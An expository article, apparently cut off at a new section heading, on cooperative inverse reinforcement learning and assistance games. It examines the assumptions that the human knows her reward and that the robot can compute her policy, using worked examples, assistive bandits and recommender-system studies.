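# Two demanding assumptions of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the human knows the reward function, and the robot can compute the human's policy

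## The CIRL game and what it asks of the human and the robot

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing that person's goal. The model is a game between a human and a robot, where "robot" stands for any AI system. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people want when people often state it wrongly. Later papers mostly call the game an assistance game, but Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he keeps that name for a wider family in which CIRL is the simplest member.

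In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and the system searches for a policy that maximises reward over time. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can observe. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer instead watches someone act and works out which reward function would make that behaviour optimal.

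Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to two flaws in using IRL to solve the alignment problem. First, a robot that watches a person get coffee every morning, and adopts the reward function it infers, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by making the robot's objective the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The deeper flaw is that IRL treats the human as an expert acting alone, which is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee should show it where the spare supplies are and what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. IRL excludes such demonstrations because it assumes the human is getting coffee efficiently.

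### The game

A CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S, the states of the world, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the possible values of the reward parameter θ, which stands for whatever the human wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, a single number that both players receive.
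- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start of the game, the initial state and θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, the players observe the state, choose their actions, receive the reward and see each other's action. T then produces the next state. In some later versions, the human moves first in each step, so the robot can respond to her action immediately. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines the game this way.

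The human's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the robot's can depend only on what has happened. An optimal policy pair maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over P₀. Teaching and learning appear even though R has no term for either, because the human's reward depends on what the robot does later, which depends on what the robot has learned about θ.

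### One coordinator in place of two players

Planning is hard in cooperative games where each player has private information. Each player may need beliefs about what the other has seen and about the other's beliefs, and the general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete. CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because its only private fact is θ, which the human learns before the first move.

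Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state and acts on a probability distribution over it. The agent is an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule that lists an action for every possible value of θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every value of θ for which the rule prescribed a different one. The hidden state of this POMDP is the world state together with θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values.

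*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out a proof that the best coordinator does exactly as well as the best pair of policies, because each can simulate the other. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by writing down, at each step, what the human's policy prescribes for each θ after the history so far. Conversely, the human and the robot can reproduce any coordinator strategy by each running a copy of it. The robot can do this because it sees everything the coordinator sees, and the human applies the resulting rule to her own θ.

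An optimal agent in a POMDP needs only its belief, and the coordinator lacks exactly the same information as the robot. So there is an optimal pair of policies that doesn't need the full history. The robot's policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, and the human's depends only on those and θ itself.

This is a large simplification, but it leaves two demands in plain view. The human's policy takes the robot's belief as an input, so she has to keep track of what the robot currently thinks she wants. And the coordinator's list has to cover every θ, including all the ones the human does not have, because what an action reveals depends on what she would have done had she wanted something else. (The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of values of θ, which makes the reduced problem expensive in its turn.)

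### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper has an example small enough to work through by hand. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples bring a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q. The human moves once, making two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. Then the robot moves once, making 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. At the start, the robot considers every θ equally likely.

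If the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. An IRL robot assumes she follows this policy. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Because the robot will learn nothing more, it does best to act as though θ were 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

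Now let θ be 0.49, so that staples are very slightly the better product.

| Human makes | Worth now | Robot replies with | Worth of the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The human would make two staples if she were working alone, but she should make one paperclip and one staple when the robot is watching. She gives up 0.02 units of value by doing so, and the robot then produces 50 units instead of 45.9.

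In effect she is choosing among 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. The middle option is best when 51 is at least both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds for θ between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). A robot that expects this new policy still gives the same three replies, so neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The example proves that acting as an expert in isolation is not always the human's best response to a robot that interprets her actions by assuming she does so.

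The gain at 0.49 is not typical. Averaged over all values of θ, the teaching policy earns about 69.27 and the solitary expert 69.00, so the example shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence about its size. A grid-navigation experiment in the same paper found a much larger effect. For each of 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the human steered a path, and the robot ran IRL on it and then acted alone. When the human's path was an approximate best response to the robot's learning method, regret (the reward lost compared with a robot that knows θ) fell from 11.3 to 0.2 with three reward features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. But the "human" was an algorithm that knew θ and how the robot learned. One referee who reviewed *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for NIPS 2016, the machine-learning conference that published it, wanted to see real data before believing that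 the model works in practice.

An expert acting alone needs to know only whether θ is above or below one half, but a teacher needs to know where θ lies relative to 41/92 and 51/92. If θ is 0.49 and she thinks it is 0.44, she makes two staples and the pair gets a reward of 46.92 instead of 51. If θ is 0.40 and she thinks it is 0.46, she makes one paperclip and one staple, and the pair gets 51 instead of the 55.2 it would have got from 92 staples. Without the robot, neither mistake would have reduced her reward, because all four values are below one half.

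The robot has to know the human's policy to infer θ from what she makes. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, θ is exactly 0.5 if she is a solitary expert, but anywhere between 0.446 and 0.554 if she is the teacher. The robot's best reply is the same in both cases only because it has just three actions. Suppose instead that she signals backwards, making two paperclips when she wants staples. If the robot expects this, the pair does almost as well as with the normal code. At θ = 0.1 they collect 81.2 instead of 82.8, and neither player has a reason to change. If the robot assumes she is using the normal code, it makes 90 paperclips and the total is 9.2.

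### An optimal pair is not a solved game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best that the two players can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the human sees θ. They state that computing this pair is not the same as solving the game, because a real robot faces coordination problems and uncertainty about the other player's strategy. Their reduction is a centralised computation, which assumes that someone can program both players to follow the plan. They concede that this may not be feasible in reality, but think the computed plan might still help to train people as teachers. They leave to future research how two independent players would arrive at matching policies, a problem they call "equilibrium acquisition".

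Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation shows in more detail what can go wrong, using a game in which a human demonstrates a route on a map without lava and the robot must later choose between a map with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it just as much, and her other preferences are the same in both cases. Several routes are equally good for both types of human. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and if the robot ignores her choice, she has no reason to choose differently. Neither can improve the outcome by changing policy alone, so the robot's choice of map remains no better than chance. If they had a convention that one route means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad", the robot would always choose correctly. The opposite convention would work equally well, so there are several optimal pairs of policies,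 but a robot following one convention would completely misread a human following the opposite one. Hadfield-Menell writes, "We can not actually plan for H", where H is the human; a designer can influence her behaviour only indirectly.

When asked on AXRP how to treat equilibria in these games, Hadfield-Menell answered "Carefully." He thinks they are mainly useful for finding limits. If even the best possible pair of policies leaves the robot ignorant of some part of what the human wants, that setting needs more interaction or more information before anyone deploys a robot in it. This use is defensible but modest, and it doesn't establish how a robot should act with a particular human.

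### The assumptions, one at a time

The assumptions that the human knows the reward and that the robot can work out how she will act include at least five conditions, which can fail separately.

The parameter θ is drawn once and stays fixed for the whole game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this slightly by allowing a different preference in each round, but the whole sequence must be set before play begins. The paper includes a proof that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally if preferences can adapt during play.

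The human knows θ. On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked how realistic this was, and the answer brought out a tension with the condition that θ stays fixed. If θ is something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, it may well be constant, but then it is doubtful that she observes it, and its connection to her behaviour could be extremely complicated. If θ is closer to how she feels on a given day, she plausibly does observe it and act on it, but it does not stay constant. Each reading of θ saves one condition at the expense of the other. A post on the Alignment Forum, *learning known information when the information is not*, makes a blunter objection: people do not have a true reward function to consult. They have a collection of partial models with clear preferences in familiar situations, and a "true" θ would exist only after some process had synthesised these into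 one. The post accepts that useful systems can come out of the assumption, but holds that its falsity can do serious harm. (Hadfield-Menell and others have since studied a game in which the human starts out ignorant of θ and learns it from experience.)

Knowing θ is a weaker condition than being able to state it, and critics of CIRL sometimes confuse the two. In the formal definition, "knows" means only that the human's action can depend on θ. In the office-supply example, the human makes one of each item without ever telling the robot that θ is 0.49. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe a human who wants a particular meal but cannot tell the robot which, and can only start preparing ingredients. People's inability to write down what they value is therefore not an objection to CIRL,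 and is closer to being its motivation.

The definition also allows the human to state θ directly. Filan pointed out that if the human's actions include typing, one equilibrium is that she types out her reward function and leaves the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell agreed but called this incredibly brittle, because a small mismatch between how she encodes her preferences and how the robot decodes them can leave the robot minimising what she wanted to maximise. Demonstrations carry less information but fail less severely, since they rely only on people doing roughly what they want.

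Acting well on θ is a further skill. A human can know that staples are worth 0.51 to her and still make two of them because she has not thought to work out what the robot will conclude from her choice.

Both players share the prior P₀. The human needs it to compute the robot's belief, which she must know to tell which action will teach the robot most. One of the NIPS referees found it strange that she should know a probability distribution over her own preferences, when she could simply have them, and suggested reading P₀ as the robot's initial belief, but she would still need to know it. The prior must also give the true θ a nonzero probability, because no amount of evidence can raise it from zero. If the prior is only off by a factor of two, as Filan remarked, the robot can recover with more evidence. Hadfield-Menell thinks that in practice priors exclude the true θ because they are missing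 features. His example was Facebook, which can measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

CIRL assumes that the human plays her part of the optimal policy pair. Malik and colleagues note that the robot policy from the original reduction is optimal only if she always picks the optimal action, which they call unrealistic, citing decades of research on human decision-making. The condition also requires more than being good at the task. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a human who wants to teach a robot optimally has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and that for complicated robots a plain near-optimal demonstration could be easier to give. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to move towards teaching. That seems plausible for people who train robots for a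 living, but they would still not come close to following the exact thresholds in the office-supply game.

The last assumption is that the robot can compute that policy. This can fail even when the human plays perfectly, because the robot must know what she would have done under every other θ to interpret her actions. The robot's change of belief depends on both the action it saw and the human's entire policy, which in turn depends on the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify this as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Ten years after the original paper, they still describe exact solutions as intractable in general, and their own exact method covers a special class of games in which one human action reveals what she wants. Even unlimited computing power would not be enough, since a game can have several optimal policy pairs and the robot has to work out which one its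 human is following.

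## A human who is still learning what she likes: the assistive bandit

Someone arranging a new desk may not know which layout suits her until she has worked at it for a while. Some of her requests to a robot helping her move things are experiments, and a robot that takes each one as a sign of what she likes will draw the wrong conclusions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation as a game. The reward parameter θ is fixed, unlike in games where preferences change, but the human doesn't know θ when play begins and learns about it only by trying things.

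### The game

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial and error. A player faces N options, called arms, and pulls one in each round. Each arm's payout varies randomly around its own average, which she does not know. To earn a high total, she has to split her rounds between trying arms to learn about them (exploration) and pulling the one that looks best so far (exploitation). Here θ is the list of payout parameters, one for each arm. Regret is the gap between the best arm's average and the average of the arm pulled, added up over all rounds.

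Chan and colleagues put a robot between the player and the machine. Each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot pulls an arm, which may or may not be the one she suggested, based on her suggestions and its own past pulls.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payout.

In a CIRL game the human knows θ from the start, and the difficulty is conveying it to the robot. In the assistive bandit, neither of them knows θ at first. The human learns about it from the payouts, while the robot gets only her suggestions. The robot also decides which payouts she sees, so it partly controls what she learns.

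### Helping someone who knows, and someone who doesn't

Suppose first that the human does know θ but sometimes slips. In each round, independently of the others, she suggests arm i with probability fᵢ, and she suggests the best arm j* more often than any other. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot which always pulls her most frequent suggestion so far has an expected regret of at most

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√fⱼ* − √fᵢ)²,

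where the sum runs over the worse arms, μᵢ is the average payout of arm i and μ* that of the best arm. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, so the expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The robot can only go wrong in rounds where a worse arm is level or ahead in the count of her suggestions, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the count grows. If two arms differ by 0.2 and she suggests the better one 90 percent of the time, the formula gives a total loss of at most 0.5. If she gets it right only 60 percent of the time, the limit rises to about 9.9.

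For any strategy in an ordinary bandit, there is some θ at which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the player has to keep checking arms that look worse. A robot that helps a learner has no more information than a lone player who sees every payout, so its problem is at least as hard.

Chan and colleagues therefore begin with a modest goal they call consistency, which requires the average regret per round to fall to zero in the long run. They show that a robot can achieve this with any human who is "noisily greedy", meaning that she suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot reserves some rounds for pulling each arm, whatever she suggests. In all other rounds it pulls the arm she has suggested most often. With two arms, for example, it could explore in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, switching between the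 arms, which gives 10 exploratory rounds in the first thousand and 20 in the first million. Because the exploration never stops, her average for each arm approaches its true average reward, and she comes to favour the best arm. Because the exploration also becomes rarer, the average regret it adds per round falls to zero.

The guarantee applies only in the long run. The robot counts suggestions from the first round, so if she has favoured a worse arm for 10,000 rounds, she may need about another 10,000 before the better arm has more suggestions.

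Without those reserved rounds, the same human and the same counting rule can fail permanently. Chan and colleagues prove this for a human who always suggests the arm with the best average, in a bandit with one arm of known value and one of unknown value. In an invented example, her usual lunch is worth 0.5, and she knows that. A new lunch is worth 1 to her seven times in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.7. She is curious enough to try it once, and the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion.

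| Round | She suggests | Suggestions so far (new, usual) | Robot orders | She gets | Her average for the new lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | 1, 0 | New | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Usual | 1, 1 | Usual | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Usual | 1, 2 | Usual | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | Usual | 1, 99 | Usual | 0.5 | 0 |

The first trial disappoints with probability 0.3. When it does, the pair loses an average of 0.2 per round from then on, or 19.8 by round 100, and neither player will ever do anything to end the loss. By then, a robot that assumes the human knows what she likes has seen 99 requests for the usual lunch and one for the new one, so it is almost certain that the usual lunch is better. But all 99 requests result from a single bad lunch. The formula for the informed human requires her mistakes to be independent, and here every later mistake repeats the first. Chan and colleagues describe learners' mistakes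 as "stateful and self-reinforcing" and argue that the usual assumption of random slips models them badly.

The robot did not cause this error, since a greedy human on her own would have made it too. But a robot with reserved rounds would have ordered the new lunch again at some point. Two good ones in a row, which happens 49 percent of the time, would raise her average for it to two thirds, and she would start asking for it. The only difference between the two cases is whether the robot's designer allowed for the same human still learning what she likes.

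### A poor learner who is easy to help

For any human there is a robot that does no harm, because it can copy her suggestions. If she learns well, the pair then does well too. But Chan and colleagues found that the pair does not always do better when the human is better at learning on her own.

The paper's example is a strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift", for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. If the last pull gave 1, the human suggests the same arm again. If it gave 0, she picks one of the others at random. This is a poor way to play alone because she never settles on one arm. With two arms that give 1 on 70 and 50 percent of pulls, she leaves the better arm after 30 percent of her pulls and the worse one after 50 percent, so she spends only 62.5 percent of her rounds on the better arm. On average, she earns 0.075 less per round than she would by always pulling the better arm,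 no matter how much experience she has.

If the robot knows her strategy, however, the pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit. Suppose the robot has just pulled arm 2. If she suggests arm 2 again, the arm must have paid 1, and if she suggests any other arm, it paid 0. The robot can therefore infer each payout from her next suggestion and feed the payouts into the best bandit strategy available. It no longer treats her suggestions as requests. A human who suggests one arm after every win and another after every loss would be just as useful, even if she isn't trying to choose well.

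The human in the office-supply game gave up a little reward to teach the robot. Here a bad suggestion loses no reward, because the robot decides which arm to pull. But this works only if payouts are simply good or bad, the human follows the rule exactly, and the robot knows which rule it is. If she sometimes stays with an arm after a loss out of habit, the robot will mistake those losses for wins. A person might also reasonably object to an assistant that uses her requests only as information about payouts.

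Behind the example is a general limit on how well any pair can do. Let f(t) be an upper limit on the probability that the robot pulls a wrong arm in round t, and let h₁, …, hₜ be the human's suggestions up to then. If every arm is equally likely to be the best at the outset, then

I(j*; h₁ × … × hₜ) ≥ (1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1.

The left side is the mutual information between the best arm and her suggestions, which measures in bits how much the suggestions reveal about which arm is best. Singling out one of N arms takes log₂ N bits, which the robot can get only from her suggestions. Subtracting 1 allows for the uncertainty over whether the robot is right or wrong, which is at most one bit. With an error rate of 10 percent, her suggestions must carry at least 0.8 bits about the best arm if there are four arms, and at least 2.6 if there are sixteen. With two arms, the right side is never above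 zero, so the limit places no requirement on her suggestions.

The same minimum applies to the information that her suggestions carry about the payouts she has seen. A human can learn well and still be hard to help if her suggestions reveal little about what she has observed. For regret to grow only logarithmically, the robot's error rate must fall roughly in proportion to 1/t, and the information required then rises towards log₂ N − 1. The human can't pass on what she hasn't found out, so the robot also has to make sure that she sees enough payouts from every arm. Chan and colleagues point out that a robot won't do this if it just pulls the arm it thinks is best in each round.

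### Simulated learners, and robots with the wrong idea of them

Chan and colleagues then ran experiments with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 or 0, and its chance of paying was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The humans were programs that followed one of six strategies:

- ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy): suggest the arm with the best record nine times in ten, and otherwise a random arm.
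- Win-stay, lose-shift, as above.
- Thompson sampling: keep a belief about each arm's payout and suggest each arm as often as it is likely to be the best.
- Upper credible limit (UCL): favour arms that could still plausibly turn out to be good, with some randomness. Researchers have used this as a model of how people play bandits.
- Gittins index: the optimal strategy for a lone player in an endless game where later rewards count for less.
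- ε-optimal: know θ from the start, suggest the best arm nine times in ten, and otherwise a random one.

Before letting the robot act, they tested what it could infer from five of the human's choices. They compared an observer who knew the human's strategy with one who assumed she was ε-optimal, and so already knew her preferences. They scored each observer on how much probability it gave to the true θ, using a logarithmic scale on which zero means it has learned nothing. For an ε-greedy human, the observer who knew her strategy scored 0.49 and the other scored −0.23. The second observer also scored below zero for Thompson sampling and UCL, so for three of the five learners it would have done better not to watch her at all.

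For the assistance experiments, Chan and colleagues trained a separate neural network to help each kind of human. Training was simulated, so the training program could use the payouts, which the robot would never see in play. They then paired every robot with every human. The table shows how much each robot raised or lowered the total reward compared with the human playing alone. For scale, a player who always pulled the best arm would collect about 40 over the 50 rounds.

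| Robot assumes | Human is ε-greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
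| ε-optimal (already knows) | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

With an ε-greedy learner, a robot that has the right model adds 2.13, and a robot that assumes she already knows her preferences takes away 3.95. A robot that copied her suggestions would score exactly zero, so every robot with a negative score in the table, including this one, would have done better by obeying her.

Win-stay, lose-shift gains the most from correct assistance, as the theory predicts. Its regret falls to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy, the Gittins index. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training. The same imperfection probably explains why the Gittins human, who hardly needs help, does 0.71 worse with the robot, even though it was trained for her.

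A robot that models the human as a learner can still make her worse off if it assumes the wrong kind of learner. The ε-greedy human does better with the robot trained for her but worse with any of the other five. The robot that assumes an ε-greedy human helps every other human except the Gittins player, while the robot trained for the Gittins player harms everyone except the UCL human. A designer who had to guess would therefore do well to guess ε-greedy, at least in this small bandit. Nobody has shown that this advice carries over to people. Chan and colleagues left the question of which groups of learners a single robot could serve to future work.

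They also checked the information limit. Across twelve strategies, including more and less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, they measured how much the first five choices revealed about the best arm. The more the choices revealed, the lower the regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82). The less random versions were generally easier to help. Randomness helps someone playing alone because it makes her explore, but when a robot can explore for her, it mostly makes her choices less informative.

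### Explore, observe, exploit

The division of labour is easiest to see in a variant where the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one. It sees her choice only when it gives up its turn. A robot trained for this variant first explores, pulling the arms about equally often so that she gets a good idea of each. It then observes while she chooses. For the remaining rounds it exploits what it has learned by pulling the arm it thinks is best. When Chan and colleagues trained a robot for a human who already knew θ, it skipped the exploring stage because she had nothing to find out.

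In the exploring stage, the robot chooses things that the human didn't ask for and that it has no reason to think are good. The benefit comes later, when her choices are better evidence of what she likes. This seems fine for desk layouts and lunches, but less so where one bad trial does lasting damage. A bandit can't represent such damage because every round starts afresh.

Assistance still helped ε-greedy, UCL and win-stay, lose-shift humans in this variant, and in another where the two players took turns. Win-stay, lose-shift was somewhat less attractive than before, because in both variants the human's choice takes effect whenever the robot sees it. Signalling with a bad arm now means playing that arm for a round. A robot that assumed the human already knew her preferences was again worse than no help in almost every case.

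### The robot must now know how she learns

The assistive bandit removes the assumption that the human knows θ, but it makes the other assumption of CIRL more demanding. In CIRL the robot needs to know what she would do for each possible θ. Here it needs to know what she would do after each possible series of payouts, and it doesn't see the payouts. In the POMDP that the robot faces, the hidden state contains θ and also whatever is going on in her head: her running averages, her confidence, her last disappointment. Chan and colleagues chose to train neural networks partly because tracking all this explicitly would have been too slow. (The faster CIRL algorithm of Malik and colleagues does not help here, because it needs a human who knows θ.)

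These models avoid a difficulty that CIRL leaves open, which is how the human and robot settle on one of several possible conventions. Their humans follow a fixed strategy without considering what the robot will infer from it, so the robot only has to find a best response. This simplification excludes people who deliberately teach. A human who plays win-stay, lose-shift teaches the robot well, but does so unintentionally.

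Chan and colleagues name two limits of their work. The environment has no state that actions could change, and the humans are simulated with simple bandit strategies. Later researchers have mostly kept to stateless environments and worked on the model of the human, testing it largely in simulation.

In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) studied a recommender system whose user learns how much she likes items by consuming them. The system offers one item at a time and observes only whether she accepts it. She keeps a confidence interval for the value of each item and rejects an item only when its whole interval lies below that of some other item. The system must identify her best item with an error probability of at most δ. If it could observe her rewards, the number of recommendations needed would grow with log(1/δ). With only her acceptances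 and rejections, that number grows with 1/δ for a user with a standard tendency to explore. Cutting the risk of error from 10 percent to 1 percent therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations instead of twice as many.

The reason is that the system inherits her mistakes. After she has accepted an item n times, the chance that her interval for it misses the true value shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so an early rejection may reflect bad luck. The system therefore first gives her experience by offering each item until she rejects it, then moving on to another. Once she has accepted enough items, the system treats her rejections as reliable and drops an item the first time she rejects it. This closely resembles the explore and observe stages of Chan and colleagues' robot. Yao and colleagues proved that no other method can improve much on the 1/δ growth.

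In their simulations with 100 items and a permitted error of 1 percent, the method needed about 20,300 recommendations and found the best item in all 1,000 trials. A leading algorithm that treats acceptances as ordinary rewards used about 27,500 and succeeded 93 percent of the time. Even if each "item" is a whole category of videos or restaurants, as they suggest, 20,000 recommendations is far more than most people would tolerate. The formula for the length of the first phase also includes the user's tendency to explore, so the system needs some information about how she learns before it starts.

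A second model needs less of this knowledge. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes each item by d features and treats the user's enjoyment as a weighted sum of them, with weights she doesn't know. The system shows her two items at a time and sees which one she takes. It needs only limits on how slowly her estimates improve and how erratically she explores, and a minimum for her prior experience, rather than her exact learning rule. A single number γ between 0 and ½ summarises the two limits, with 0 for a near-ideal learner. Over T rounds, the system's regret grows roughly as d² × T^(½+γ). For 10,000 rounds, the T^(½+γ) factor is 100 when γ is 0 and about 630 when γ is 0.2. When γ is ½, her estimates may never approach the true weights, and the system can't learn them from her either.

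The bad lunch problem can also occur in this model. A small bias in what the system shows her biases what she learns, which biases her choices and then the next recommendations. If she underrates the best item, she keeps turning it down and never finds out that she was wrong. Yao and colleagues prevent this by showing her items of the kinds she has least experience with until her comparisons are precise enough to use. Three existing algorithms that ignore her learning did worse in simulation, especially when she started with little experience of some kinds of item. For good learners, the method's regret grows almost as slowly as a known lower limit allows, but nobody knows how far the method is from the best possible for slow learners.

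*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) applies a related idea to decision support. The AI's recommendations teach a person about features she cannot see directly, so the value of following each recommendation changes as she learns. Repeated interaction doesn't always involve this kind of learning. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the two players meet over many rounds, but the human knows her true preference in each round, and her action is a function of it.

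### What her choices can reveal

An observer who can't intervene has a harder problem. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked how accurately an observer could estimate the value of each arm by watching someone learn to play well. They proved that the accuracy depends on how much the learner explores, whatever strategy she uses. A good learner quickly abandons the bad arms, so she leaves little evidence about how bad they are. This is consistent with the finding that skilled learners can be hard to help, though an assistant that only has to pull the best arm doesn't need to know exactly how bad the others are.

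Guo and colleagues built estimators for learners whose method the observer knows. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) assume the observer knows only that the method is close to a certain family of randomised strategies, which includes good approximations to Thompson sampling. The tradeoff is that they try to recover the learner's current beliefs rather than the true rewards. Specifically, they estimate how much worse she thinks each arm is than the one she ends up pulling most.

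Such a learner's probability of choosing an arm depends on how good she thinks it is and how unsure she is about it. The observer can calculate her uncertainty from the number of times she has tried each arm, provided it knows how unsure she was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. It can then infer her beliefs from the probabilities. This stops working once she has settled on a favourite. Someone who picks the same arm 99.9 percent of the time may think the others are slightly worse or dreadful, and her choices will look almost the same either way. The observer therefore has to learn from her while she is still undecided.

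The probabilities are also hard to estimate, since a single choice reveals very little about them. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues let the learner update her beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so that the observer could count how often she picked each arm between updates. A person arranging her desk cannot stop learning for hundreds of choices. The method still shows that an assistant might not need to know exactly how she learns. But it recovers only her opinion, which is wrong after one bad lunch, and an assistant would still have to give her the experience to correct it.

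### Biased learners and real ones

People also misjudge the rewards they see. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a human who dislikes losses more than she likes equal gains and who overrates small probabilities. Their robot had more information than the one in Chan and colleagues' work, because it saw what kind of outcome each pull produced, though not how much the human valued it. The robot looked for the values that best explained her choices given these biases, then used those values without the biases to make its own choices.

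In a bandit where the riskier arm was better, the human earned 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the robot, while an unbiased learner earned 100.44. The improvement closed about 12 percent of the gap and was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). In a bandit where the safer arm was better, her caution helped her, and the robot reduced her return from 161.41 to 159.18. These results are disappointing because the test was fairly generous, with the robot having the exact parameters of her bias in both cases.

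Instead of assuming a learning rule, researchers can estimate one from data. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) model a person's beliefs as changing with each thing she observes. They train a neural network to predict these changes from recordings of people learning a task, assuming that each action is roughly the best one given what the person believed then. The robot plans with this network and can choose actions based on what they will teach her.

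They also tested it on people. Twelve participants supplied the recordings, and ten others then used hand gestures to steer a robot arm around four points on a table. The researchers had altered the arm to drift in one direction. In some trials the robot modified the participants' commands to teach them about the drift, mostly by exaggerating it at first. Participants steered closer to the ideal with this teaching than without it (p = 0.001). The sample was small and everyone in it had a technical background, but the result is evidence that a robot can learn enough about how people learn to help them.

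These people, however, were learning how a machine moves, and the researchers knew the right answer. Tian and colleagues studied preferences only in simulation, where they gave the robot the correct goal in advance and let it lead the human to adopt that goal. The assistant in Chan and colleagues' bandit has no known answer to teach, because it can learn about θ only through a person who is still working it out.

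There is plenty of data on how people play bandits. *Centaur* (2024), a model that predicts human choices in psychology experiments, draws on five bandit experiments in which 534 people made 160,200 choices between eight options. A robot could use a model like this in place of ε-greedy or win-stay, lose-shift. But the participants in those experiments were shown their reward as a number of points. Someone trying out a desk has to judge for herself how good the afternoon was, and she may well learn differently from that.

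## A human whose preferences change during the interaction

A CIRL robot learns on the assumption that θ stays fixed throughout the game. Suppose a listener asks a music assistant for quiet records all spring and loud ones all autumn because her taste has changed. A robot that expects her to follow the optimal policy exactly will rule out "prefers loud" in spring and "prefers quiet" in autumn, leaving no possible value of θ. A robot that allows for random slips will treat one set of requests as mistakes. If slips are equally likely in both directions, it will still be playing quiet records after 100 quiet requests and 60 loud ones.

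This problem doesn't arise in the assistive bandit, because the learner's preferences are fixed. It also doesn't arise with the 2026 algorithms that let θ vary on a schedule set before play, because the robot can't change the schedule.

### Preferences that form in the act of choosing

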